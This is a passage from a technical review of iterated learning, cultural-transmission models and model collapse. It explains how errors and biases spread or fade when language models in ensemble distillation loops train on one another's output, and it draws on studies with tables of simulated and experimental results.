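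Earlier studies had found that people learn rising straight lines most easily, so the outcome fits convergence to a shared prior. But nine generations in 32 chains are too few to confirm that the chains had reached their final distribution. The result also doesn't show whether people sample or maximise, because either kind of learner could produce a strong majority for the rising line. The line's share would equal its prior probability only if people sample.

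### From prompts to repeated training

Researchers have used such chains to find out what a language model expects before it sees any evidence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, told GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to estimate the coin's chance of landing heads. A program then simulated ten new flips at that chance, and GPT-4 made a new estimate from them. Across 100 chains of 12 steps, starting from chances of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, most estimates moved close to 0 or 1. Chains of people had shown the same pattern. GPT-4 learned only from the examples in its prompt (in-context learning), so its parameters never changed.

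*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from measuring priors to predicting how models change when they learn from one another. They argued that if learners share a prior and always pick the most probable hypothesis, the chain eventually becomes certain of a hypothesis at a peak of that prior. This can't be true of every chain of maximisers, since the chains in the table with 80% reliable examples never become certain of either answer, but it does describe the tendency Ren and colleagues found in their experiments.

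In one experiment, models inferred which of several objects switched on a light. Each model saw some examples, wrote down a rule and used it to produce examples for the next generation. To create a bias, Ren and colleagues named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over generations, the models became more confident in rules that labelled the screen "off". This happened faster when the prompt created a stronger bias, and less readily when the starting rule produced stronger evidence against those rules.

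Ren and colleagues then had an external program check each generation's rule against eight original examples. Without the check, the final rules explained on average 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight, depending on the model. With it, they explained 6.5 to 7.7. The check improved accuracy but could not detect the bias, because the original examples fitted a rule with the screen "off" just as well as one with another label. For all four models in this test, at least as many chains ended with "off" with the check as without it.

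Ren and colleagues also trained the parameters of one model, Llama-2-7B. In each round, it wrote several answers to a prompt, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and training made the best answer more probable and the worst less so. Over the rounds, its answers grew much longer than those of models trained without this repetition. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth while keeping the answers helpful. A tendency toward long answers is harmless, but like sycophancy it shows only across many answers. The models in these experiments date from early 2024 or before, so the work now matters mainly as the origin of the idea.

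### Ten generations of two language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the idea with ordinary text and repeated fine-tuning. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two models with about 7 billion parameters each. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Begin with 50,000 passages of human-written text.
2. Fine-tune the base model, meaning the original pre-trained model, on the current passages.
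3. Let the fine-tuned model write 50,000 new passages, each continuing a short prompt.
4. Filter the new passages, then return to step 2 with a fresh copy of the base model.

The experiment ran for ten generations, with five independent runs per condition, and compared three filters. The first kept every passage, and the second kept a random 70%. The third, a task-based filter, kept the 70% that scored best on tests run with a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B. These tests checked whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

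Their main measure was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. They calculated it as the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in grammatical form across pairs of sentences. Human-written text scored 0.43 on average. For LLaMA-2-7B, the results were:

| Generation | No filter | Random filter | Task-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
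| 0 (human text) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Mistral-7B followed the same pattern. Without the filter, results also rose and then fell in a separate test, in which the models translated new sentences into logical formulas.

The early rise might have been a side effect of the models cleaning up inconsistent human text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started other chains from 50,000 artificial passages with completely regular grammar. Compositionality still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. The human and artificial starting texts differed in compositionality by 0.11, but after ten generations the gap was only 0.02. The gap would narrow like this if the starting text were losing its influence and the chains were approaching a state that depends on the base model.

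The rise and fall itself is weaker evidence for the Bayesian theory, because learners can converge to a prior without it. In the two-answer example, they move steadily in one direction. Guo and colleagues derive the rise and fall from experiments with people, in which languages stayed expressive only if participants had to use them to communicate. They accept that the steady amplification described by Ren and colleagues does not predict the rise and fall either.

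Verb forms show more directly how a chain can introduce an error. The models increasingly replaced irregular English past tenses with regular ones. In a controlled set of verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87 over ten unfiltered generations. Rare verbs changed first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, and by the tenth a model could write "goed". The five runs ended between 0.85 and 0.89. They shared a base model and a source of human text, in which irregular forms had been much more frequent.

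The task-based filter slowed this change, but the share of regular forms still rose to 0.71. This is probably because readers can understand "wringed", so a filter that rewards intelligible passages is unlikely to reject it. The random filter made almost no difference to either measure, so the smaller amount of text does not explain the task-based filter's effect.

Several features of the experiment limit how far these results apply to a loop of current models. Both base models date from 2023 and are tiny by current standards. Guo and colleagues note that with only five runs per condition, their nominal 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value only about 81% to 83% of the time. They also estimate that the unfiltered chains would need 17 generations to complete 95% of their change, so the values at generation ten are not final. The most important difference from an ensemble distillation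 loop is that every generation starts again from the base model. This matches the theory, in which every learner starts with the same prior, but members of a loop keep the parameters they acquired in earlier rounds.

### Removing an error from the data

All the chains in the table of two answers start with a teacher who is right, as if a developer had corrected every false answer in the first training set. With samplers and 80% reliable examples, the error rate rises to 39% after one generation and 57% after three. Correcting the data once therefore doesn't keep out an error that the learners' shared prior favours. That would require correcting later generations' data as well or changing the prior.

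The same mechanism can remove errors. If the prior gave the false answer a probability of only 0.1, a chain of samplers that started with a teacher who held that answer would end with 10% of learners holding it. Whether a shared error lasts depends on where it came from. An error that the members picked up from one faulty batch of fine-tuning data might fade over the rounds, whereas one that pre-training makes easy to learn would return. Measurements of error correlation don't distinguish between these cases, because they record only whether models give the same wrong answer.

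The argument that a unanimous error is a fixed point assumed exact copying. If copying is imperfect and the learners share a prior, the error survives only to the extent that the prior supports it. For maximisers, it survives when the prior ranks it first and the data are weak or uninformative.

How quickly a prior takes over depends on how much data each learner sees. Chazelle and Wang proved that a chain of samplers can keep its starting hypothesis indefinitely, with any chosen probability below one, if each learner sees slightly more data than the last. The required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the learner's position in the chain. In the example above, with 80% reliable examples, their formula gives 52 examples for the first learner, 77 for the tenth and 103 for the hundredth. These are enough to give the true answer a 95% chance of surviving at every generation,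 though fewer might do.

A loop that trains on a lot of data may thus stay close to its starting point for three or four rounds, even if it would eventually return to the prior. Guo and colleagues observed a similar dependence on data. Compositionality peaked at generation three when they used 50,000 passages per generation, but at generation one or two when they used 5,000. So if an error has not returned by the end of a short experiment, that is only weak evidence that it would stay away in a longer one.

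### Where the Bayesian picture may fail

The theory assumes a learner weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. Guo and colleagues call the correspondence structural and say it is an open question when fine-tuning approximates sampling from a posterior. Zhu and Griffiths go further and describe neural networks as far from idealised Bayesian learners. They limited their experiments to in-context learning partly for that reason.

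It is also unclear whether a fine-tuned language model behaves more like a sampler or a maximiser, and the two can lead to very different outcomes. Griffiths and Kalish mention that the usual method of training neural networks can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis, which suggests amplification. But they also show that a learner that averages its predictions over all hypotheses produces the same chain of data as a sampler, and a network trained to match the frequencies in its data might be closer to this averaging learner. In the two-answer example, the outcome could therefore be anything from an even split to complete dominance of the false answer.

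The way models generate text creates a further mismatch. Bayesian learners in the theory know how their teacher produces data and allow for it. Guo and colleagues generated text with settings that favour probable words and exclude the least probable ones, then trained the next model as if this text showed the full range of its teacher's language. When they favoured probable words more strongly, compositionality after ten generations was 0.24 instead of 0.31. When they removed this preference but still excluded the least probable words, it was 0.37. With ideal samplers, such a difference could only reflect how fast the chains approach their end state. Here the chains might also be heading towards different end states, which would then depend on the generation settings as well as the model's prior.

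Bayesian samplers also never lose a hypothesis permanently, because any hypothesis with a positive prior can reappear. Networks trained repeatedly on model output can permanently lose rare events, which is one meaning of model collapse and has its own statistical explanations. A shared preference for common words and a purely statistical loss of rare ones would look much alike in the output, but they would need different remedies. More data per generation would reduce sampling losses but only delay the effect of a prior.

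Finally, the theory requires every learner in every generation to have the same prior. Smith notes that most models and experiments assume this, and that what happens when learners have different biases is still an open question. Members of an ensemble learn from several teachers and may have different priors. If they also keep their parameters between rounds, each round changes their priors for the next. An error that was at first only easy to learn could then become part of the starting point for further training. A chain in which every learner starts fresh cannot test this possibility.

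## Learners with several teachers

Each member of an ensemble distillation loop learns from several models at once, which changes the long-run result of repeated learning. Griffiths and Kalish showed that when each learner has one teacher and samples its answer from its posterior, the distribution of answers converges to the learners' shared prior. When each learner has several teachers, almost all learners can end up with the same answer, and which answer spreads often depends on how many learners held it at the start. A weak prior only shifts the starting share an answer needs in order to spread, while a strong prior can make the same answer spread whatever its starting share.

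### A tipping point in place of the prior

Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, compared two infinitely large populations of samplers that differed only in who taught whom. In the terms used earlier, everyone holds either a false answer F or a true answer T, and each example shows its teacher's answer with probability 1 − ε. In one population, a learner gets all its examples from one randomly chosen member of the previous generation. In the other, a new member is chosen at random for each example. In both populations, the learner computes a posterior as if a single teacher had produced all the examples, and samples one answer from it.

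Suppose a share p of the population holds F. A random example then shows F with probability q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. If learners see three examples from separately chosen teachers, the share in the next generation is

p′ = a₃q³ + 3a₂q²(1 − q) + 3a₁q(1 − q)² + a₀(1 − q)³,

where aₖ is the posterior probability of F after k examples of F and 3 − k of T. Smith's main example has a prior of 0.6 for F and noise of 0.05, which gives a₃ ≈ 1, a₂ = 0.966, a₁ = 0.073 and a₀ ≈ 0. The table shows the share of learners who hold F, calculated from two starting points.

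| Generation | One teacher, from 0.5 | One teacher, from 0.4 | Several teachers, from 0.5 | Several teachers, from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.406 | 0.515 | 0.388 |
| 5 | 0.513 | 0.427 | 0.626 | 0.303 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 0.544 | 0.488 | 0.983 | 0.032 |
| Long run | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.983 | 0.032 |

With one teacher each, both populations slowly approach 60%. With several teachers, Smith found a critical starting share for F of about 44.65%. F ends up with 98% of the population if it starts above that share, but only about 3% if it starts below, even though every learner's prior favours it. The majority-vote map in the toy loop had the same shape, with its tipping point at 50%.

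The cause is how a Bayesian learner treats a mixed sample. If i examples show F and j show T, the evidence favours F by a factor of ((1 − ε)/ε)^(i − j), where ε is the noise rate. With 5% noise, two examples of F and one of T favour F by 19 to 1, because the learner attributes the T example to noise rather than to a teacher who disagrees.

F can take over even when each learner sees very little data. When Smith started with an even split and gave F a prior of only 0.51, F ended at 51% with one example per learner, 55% with two and 98% with three. Raising the prior to 0.9 increased the three-example result only to 99%. More data made the outcome more extreme here, whereas less data did so in the chains of maximisers. The number of teachers also matters. With a prior of 0.6 and twelve examples per learner, F ended at 60% when all twelve came from one teacher and at nearly 100% when they came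 from two.

A strong prior can still decide the outcome alone. In Smith's equation with three examples, the tipping point falls from 45% to about 37% when the prior for F rises from 0.6 to 0.7. At 0.8 there is no tipping point, and F takes over even if nobody held it at first. Correcting every member once would therefore keep out an error that their shared prior favours slightly, but not one that it favours strongly. In a chain with single teachers, the same correction would not keep out even a slightly favoured error.

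Smith repeated the analysis on a smaller version of Dowman and colleagues' model of regular and irregular languages, using 27 languages instead of 256. One language again dominated, but only when learners saw at least about six examples. With fewer, they could not identify the leading language reliably enough for it to spread. Some languages of middling prior probability ended up rarer than those with the lowest prior probability, so the final frequencies did not even preserve the prior's ranking.

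### What learners assume about their teachers

Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found that two samplers per generation were enough to break convergence to the prior. They explain that data pooled from teachers with different hypotheses follow a mixture that is not among the hypotheses the learners consider. The proof of convergence for single teachers requires learners to know how their data arose. The outcome still matched the prior when the hypotheses were hard to tell apart and the priors were weak.

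Burkett and Griffiths (2010), in *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers*, modeled agents that could learn several languages. When these agents expected strongly enough that their teachers spoke several, the outcome reflected the prior again, whereas a single language quickly dominates when agents can learn only one. A master's thesis listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography made the learners more realistic and found that the strength of this expectation still affected the outcome.

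A simplified case without noise shows why the expectation matters. Suppose each learner first guesses that 60% of its teachers hold F and gives that guess as much weight as three examples. After the learner sees three real examples, its estimate is on average halfway between 60% and the true share. If learners then give F at the rate they estimated, a population that starts at 40% moves to 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%. The population approaches 60% from any starting point.

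In *Genetic biasing through cultural transmission*, Dediu (2009) also had agents learn probabilities instead of choosing one fixed language. With one agent per generation, samplers and maximisers differed as in earlier work. Two maximisers per generation behaved like a single maximiser, but a maximiser paired with an equally biased sampler behaved like a sampler. Dediu tried 931 pairings of agents with various learning rules and biases, and only six failed to settle on a shared language.

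Dediu then simulated populations spread over a grid of 100 regions, with births, deaths and migration. Agents learned mostly from their mothers, less from the rest of their group and least from neighbouring groups. The difference between samplers and maximisers disappeared, and when all agents had the same bias, both types stayed close to the prior. Dediu could not say which assumption was responsible. No takeover like Smith's occurred, probably because the agents could represent a mixed community.

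A language model trained on every member's separate answers can also learn a mixture, giving F 60% of the time, so a takeover isn't inevitable. But the tipping point could return if the aggregator kept only the majority answer, or if members always gave their most probable answer.

### Shared biases and unequal biases

Adding teachers reduces the random differences between learners but does not reduce a bias they share. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (Kirby and Sonderegger, 2015) models a vowel that all speakers pronounce slightly off target in the same direction, by λ on average. When learners have no prior, they estimate the target from what they hear, so the population's average target shifts by λ per generation, whether each learner has one teacher, two, or the entire previous generation.

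The spread between speakers depends on the number of teachers. If each learner has one teacher, the spread grows without limit. With two, its variance settles at 2σ²/(n − 1), and with the whole population as teachers, at σ²/(n − 1), where n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of a single speaker's pronunciations. When Kirby and Sonderegger gave learners a simple prior against change, the drift stopped at a point that didn't depend on the number of teachers. Models in a distillation loop could likewise agree closely while all drifting in the same direction, so the drift couldn't be detected from their agreement.

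Even the size of the group hardly matters for identical maximisers. Ferdinand and Zuidema point out that learners with the same prior and the same data all choose the same hypothesis, except when two hypotheses tie. Ten such learners that produce five examples each therefore act like one learner that produces fifty. An ensemble of copies of one model, all trained on the same joint answers, may come close to this case.

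When priors differ, the most biased learners can have more influence than their numbers suggest. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found this in four simulation studies in *When extremists win* and supported it with an experiment on people. For example, in a chain like those in the previous section, each learner might see one example that is 80% reliable, with half of the learners having no preference and the other half having a prior of 0.99 for F. The average prior is 74.5%, but the chain ends with 80% of learners holding F, or 90% if the examples are 95% reliable. The neutral learners mostly pass on what they receive, so they counteract the biased ones less when they copy more faithfully.

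Ferdinand and Zuidema found that when samplers pooled their data, mixed groups instead ended at the average of what each type would have reached alone. The advantage of biased learners therefore seems to depend on how the group shares its data, so a developer couldn't assume that either result would hold for a loop of models.

### Copying the majority

Conformist transmission, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled in 1985, produces a takeover without Bayes' rule. It is a tendency to adopt common behaviours more often than their frequency alone would predict. In a simple version, each learner observes three people. If two of the three show a behaviour, an unbiased learner adopts it with probability 2/3 and a conformist with probability (2 + D)/3, where D measures the strength of conformism from 0 to 1. If only one shows it, the conformist's probability is (1 − D)/3. A behaviour's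 share p then changes to

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1).

At D = 0 the share stays the same, as the group's mean did under averaging in the toy loop. At D = 1 the equation becomes 3p² − 2p³, which is the majority-vote map. For every D above 0, the unanimous states at 0 and 1 are stable and the even split is a tipping point. Weaker conformism leads to the same end states more slowly. A behaviour that starts at 60% takes about four generations to reach 90% at D = 1 and about 38 at D = 0.1. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, illustrate conformism with a rise from 60% to 65% in one generation, which implies a D of about 1.

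If the aggregator favours the majority only slightly, the loop could therefore look almost neutral over three or four rounds while still moving towards unanimity.

### Averaging, and an agent who never updates

In DeGroot averaging, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted mean of its own and other agents' opinions. An opinion is a number, such as the probability of giving a false answer. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, write the rule as

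xᵢ(k + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(k),

where xᵢ(k) is agent i's opinion after k rounds and wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to one.

One of their examples has three agents. A and C each average their own opinion with B's, and B averages all three. Suppose that at first C always gives the false answer and A and B never do. The table compares the outcome when all three update with the outcome when C keeps its opinion.

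| Round | A, all update | B, all update | C, all update | A, C fixed | B, C fixed | C, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.444 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.270 | 0.286 | 0.301 | 0.518 | 0.678 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.806 | 0.871 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 1 |
| Long run | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

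When all three update, they reach a consensus at 2/7, or about 0.286. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that the consensus is a weighted mean of the starting opinions, here with weights of 2/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for C. B has the largest weight because both A and C take its opinion into account. If C never updates, its weight becomes 1, and A and B end up always giving the false answer, even though they started out right and outnumbered C. C would have the same weight if it were right, and would then remove any error in A and B.

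If every agent gives its own opinion some weight, a consensus forms whenever at least one agent influences all the others, directly or through intermediaries. As in the toy loop, the opinions stay within their initial range.

A group can't reach consensus if two of its agents disagree and never update. In one of Proskurnikov and Tempo's examples, a third agent that gives both the same weight settles halfway between them. In a distillation loop, a fixed set of correct human answers would act much like an agent that never updates. If the ensemble also contained a member that was always wrong and never updated, the other members would end up with a compromise between the two that depended on the weights.

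Agents can also be partly stubborn. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) describes as a major extension of DeGroot's, such agents mix their original opinion back in at every step. A member would be partly stubborn if developers penalised it for moving away from its base model. The penalty would protect it from other members' errors, but also preserve any error the base model already had.

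### Models with a common base

Most of these results hold even when the learners aren't independent. Smith's takeover, the drift in pronunciation and the equivalence between many maximisers and one all assume learners with identical priors, and models fine-tuned from the same base fit that assumption better than people do. The equations for conformism and averaging apply to opinions of any origin. However, a tipping point matters only on questions where members disagree, and members that share a base may all begin on the wrong side of it.

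The argument that conformists tend to be right depends on some independence among those they copy. Henrich and Boyd explain that common behaviours are a useful guide because other people have been tested by the environment or have learned from it themselves. Models that learned a mistake from the same pre-training text don't meet this condition. Results about unequal priors also depend on members being different, and copies of one model would differ only after separate fine-tuning.

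All of these theories also simplify fine-tuning by tracking a single opinion or language, whereas training a network on one set of questions can change its answers to others. Unrelated training might therefore weaken or spread a shared error, and none of the equations can predict which.

### Individual learning and selection

Human groups do abandon false beliefs, and the theory of cultural evolution attributes this partly to individual learning. John Tooby objected that conformism strong enough to preserve cultural differences would also stop a newly useful behaviour from spreading. Henrich and Boyd later simulated groups in an environment that occasionally changed which of two behaviours was better. In each generation, people copied others, learned from the environment, and moved between groups, and those with the worse behaviour were then less likely to survive.

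Strong conformism still evolved in the simulations, but alongside individual learning. People ended up doing about a third of their learning individually when the environment stayed the same in 98% of generations, and about four fifths when it stayed the same in only 70%. These figures assume that individual learning identified the better behaviour 84% of the time.

A rough calculation, simpler than Henrich and Boyd's model, shows how individual learning can overcome a unanimous error. Suppose everyone holds a false belief, and each new learner either consults the environment, and is then right 84% of the time, or adopts the majority view of three people. If 10% of learners consult the environment, the share of people who hold the false belief settles at about 88%. If 15% do, it eventually falls below 3%. Copying the majority keeps the false belief common until the share who consult the environment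 passes about 14%. Beyond that, copying makes the group far more accurate than those who consult the environment, who are wrong 16% of the time.

This works only because the individual learners consult something other than the group and are right more often than wrong. A model that reconsiders an answer using the same parameters has no such outside source, and it may not be right more often than wrong on questions where pre-training misled it.

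Selection by success also needs variation. In Henrich and Boyd's model, the better behaviour becomes more common because people who have it survive more often. If everyone has the same false belief, all are equally likely to survive, so selection can't remove the belief until individual learning or migrants from other groups introduce an alternative. A loop that kept its best-scoring members could remove a shared error in the same way, but only if at least one member sometimes gave a better answer and the score didn't come from models that shared the error.

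## Model collapse when several models train on one another

Models that train repeatedly on model output can lose accuracy or variety, even when none of them was biased toward that result beforehand. Researchers call this model collapse, and most have studied it in a single model training on its own output. When several models train on one another, a fixed source of data, such as human text, can stop their random errors from building up. Whether it also removes an error that all the models had at the start depends on the source, since another model with the same error would help preserve that error.

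### One model and its own output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. In its simplest case, a program fits a normal distribution to a sample, draws a new sample of the same size from the fitted distribution, and fits again. Over many repetitions, the estimated mean can drift arbitrarily far from the true mean, while the spread shrinks towards zero.

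This procedure discards the old data at every step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and collapse no longer occurred.

Some of the disagreement that followed was about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. Three require the error on real data to rise, either by any amount, catastrophically or without limit. Four concern the distribution of the output: it loses variance, rare cases disappear, distinct groups of cases vanish or merge, or invented cases appear. The last is a change in how much a model gains from additional data. In one experiment, an image generator's error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it said that the model had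 collapsed, because they counted any increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed about the same result because they required the error to grow without limit.

The same simulation can look different depending on whether collapse is defined by lost diversity or by error. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) ran 10,000 chains that repeatedly estimated the variance of a normal distribution, starting from a true value of 1 and using 100 samples per round. After 500 rounds, more than 70% of the chains had lost nearly all their diversity, with a variance below 0.05. Yet the average squared error exceeded 12,000 because the variance grew very large in a few chains.

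Most of these definitions are based on deterioration, so they can miss an error that was present from the start and persists without getting worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) similarly distinguishes collapse from the transfer of a trait through distillation, since a trait need not make a model perform worse.

### Random drift and shared bias

A small extension of the normal-distribution example separates the two. Suppose K members estimate a quantity whose true value is μ, and all of them start at μ + b, where b is a bias they share. In each round:

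1. Every member generates n numbers scattered around its current estimate with variance σ².
2. The members pool all Kn numbers.
3. Each member adopts the mean of the pool as its new estimate.

The mean of the pool differs from the previous estimate by a random amount with variance σ²/(Kn). These amounts are independent from round to round, so their variances add up, and after t rounds the variance is tσ²/(Kn). The expected estimate is still μ + b. The expected squared error is therefore

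b² + tσ²/(Kn).

The table uses b = 0.5, σ = 1 and n = 100.

| Members | Standard deviation of the drift after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.5 |

Adding members slows the drift, even if they are copies of one model, because each draws its own random sample. The bias stays, and a larger group is less likely to lose it by chance. After 100 rounds, a single member has a 31% chance of having drifted to or past the true value, ten members have a 6% chance, and a hundred have practically none.

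Training can also add a new bias in every round, as in the earlier model of a changing vowel. Xu and colleagues analysed an estimator that overshoots by 1/√n each time. With one member and 100 samples, that adds 0.1 per round, or 10 after 100 rounds, while the random drift has a standard deviation of only 1 by then. They proved that an unbiased estimator stays near the true value if the sample size grows somewhat faster than the round number t, whereas this biased one requires growth faster than t². Text generation is an obvious source of such bias because the usual settings favour probable words, as they did in the chains of language models described earlier.

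### Which models learn from which

In a real group of models, each may learn from only some of the others. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent each model as a node and draw an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. A node with no incoming arrows never updates, and can be a source of natural data, such as human text, or a frozen model, with fixed parameters. In each round, every model generates data using its parameters from the previous round, and each learning model trains on the data from every node with an arrow pointing to it.

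Wu and colleagues compare a model's error, r, with the error r* it would have had after training on the same amount of natural data. In their linear models, these errors are expected squared distances from the true parameters. A model collapses if the ratio r/r* has no upper limit as the rounds continue:

lim sup r/r* = ∞ as t → ∞.

For the pooled estimates above, with no starting bias, r is tσ²/(Kn) and r* is σ²/(Kn), so the ratio is t and the group collapses however many members it has. More members reduce the absolute error, but the same amount of natural data would have reduced it just as much.

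Wu and colleagues proved that a learning model avoids collapse if and only if a source that does not update reaches it, and such a source also reaches every learning model whose output can influence it. The source can reach a model directly or through other models.

Their five-node example shows why the second condition matters. Node 1 supplies natural data to model 2, which also trains on the output of model 5. Models 3, 4 and 5 distil from one another and have no other data. No stable source reaches them, so all three collapse. Model 2 collapses too, however large its share of natural data, as long as it keeps taking a fixed share from model 5.

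Suppose each model estimates a single number, and models 3, 4 and 5 each train on n samples from each of the other two, with all datasets drawn separately. Their shared error follows a random walk, so its variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If model 2 takes 10% of its data from model 5, it takes on 10% of model 5's error and therefore 1% of model 5's variance. Because model 5's variance grows without limit, model 2's does too. The table gives the ratios of r to r*.

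| Round | Models 3, 4 and 5 | Model 2, 50% natural data | Model 2, 90% natural data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 21 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 201 | 51 | 11 |

Collapse in this sense refers to what happens in the long run. If 90% of model 2's data were natural, a developer who stopped after three rounds would hardly notice any damage to it.

Adding one arrow can make a whole group of models collapse. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, four models learn directly or indirectly from a fifth that never updates, and none of them collapses. If the fifth starts to learn from one of the four, all five collapse, even though one of them still receives some natural data. In simulations of regression models with 1,000 samples per arrow, the ratios stayed below 5 without the extra arrow, but the largest exceeded 80 after 50 rounds with it. Image generators trained on handwritten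 digits and small photographs showed the same difference, although the theorem doesn't cover them. These generators kept their parameters from one round to the next, as members of an ensemble distillation loop do.

In the pure form of that loop, every member learns from every other and there is no stable source, so by this criterion they all collapse. If just one member also trains on natural data in every round, those data reach all the others through it, and none of them collapses. A frozen model would work equally well as a stable source.

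### What a stable source does to a shared bias

Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes that every model, including those that never update, starts from data drawn from the true population. The starting errors are therefore random, and the models have no bias in common. The theorem shows when accurate models stay accurate, but it does not address whether models that start with a shared bias lose it.

Such a bias can also persist without meeting the definition of collapse. With ten members and b = 0.5 in the earlier example, the squared bias alone is 0.25, while training on the same amount of natural data would give an expected squared error of 0.001, a ratio of about 250. If a stable source stops the drift, the ratio can stay near 250 forever, but this doesn't count as collapse because the ratio has an upper limit.

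A stable source acts on the bias like the agent who never updated in DeGroot averaging, and draws the group to its own value. If it supplies a share w of the training data in every round, centred on a value c, the expected estimate m changes to

m′ = (1 − w)m + wc.

The distance from c is multiplied by 1 − w each round. At w = 10%, 35% of the distance remains after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. The variance of the random drift no longer grows without limit and, for the same w, levels off at about 5.3 times the sampling variance of one round.

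Unbiased natural data have c = μ, whereas a frozen copy of one of the members has c = μ + b.

| Training data in each round | Random drift | Shared starting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Joint output only | Grows without limit | Stays the same on average |
| Joint output and a frozen member's output | Has a limit | Stays, and returns after a disturbance |
| Joint output and unbiased natural data | Has a limit | Fades |

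In the toy loop's terms, the frozen model turns a neutral fixed point into a stable one. Human data that contain the same mistake would have the same effect. A developer who added a frozen model to prevent collapse could make a shared error harder to remove than in the pure loop.

### Filling one another's gaps

Members with different gaps in their knowledge can repair some errors without new data. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied models that mix their original human data with the group's pooled output. They proved for linear models that a model with incomplete data can start with a biased estimate and end up unbiased, because the other models' output carries the missing information.

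Their equations also imply that if no member has human data about some quantity, the generated data about it reflect only the members' starting guesses. If those guesses share a bias, training on the generated data gives no reason to expect the bias to shrink.

Vu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a language model, one on science questions and the other on grade-school mathematics, and both on a shared set of text from books. They then retrained both copies for up to 15 generations with different shares of generated text. The table gives the prediction loss (lower is better) for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

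| Model and test | At the start | After 15 generations, no generated data | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the training data was generated by models, each model learned much of the other's subject and lost little of its own. When all the data was generated, the mathematics model became clearly worse at mathematics. Groups of three models gave similar results.

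The models' answers also became more alike. With half the data generated, their average similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. Without any exchange, it fell slightly on both. Successful learning would produce some of this convergence, since two models that know the right answer will give similar answers. Vu and colleagues warn that models could also converge on particular viewpoints, but they didn't test for that. The two models in each pair also came from the same base model, so they probably shared errors from pre-training, which neither measure would have isolated.

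### More models with less data each

Hodel and West (2025) ran the collapse experiment closest to an ensemble distillation loop, in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and fine-tuned each copy on its part. In every later round, they pooled and shuffled the output of all the copies, divided it equally among the copies and trained again. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

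The single model did best if the process stopped after two or three rounds, but the group of four did best on average over ten rounds, for both kinds of model Hodel and West tested. The group of sixteen started badly, because each member had seen so little text, but improved over time. When Hodel and West ran one experiment for 20 rounds, the best number of models rose further. Larger models deteriorated faster when there were only one or two of them. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text each round helped, though the number of models mattered more.

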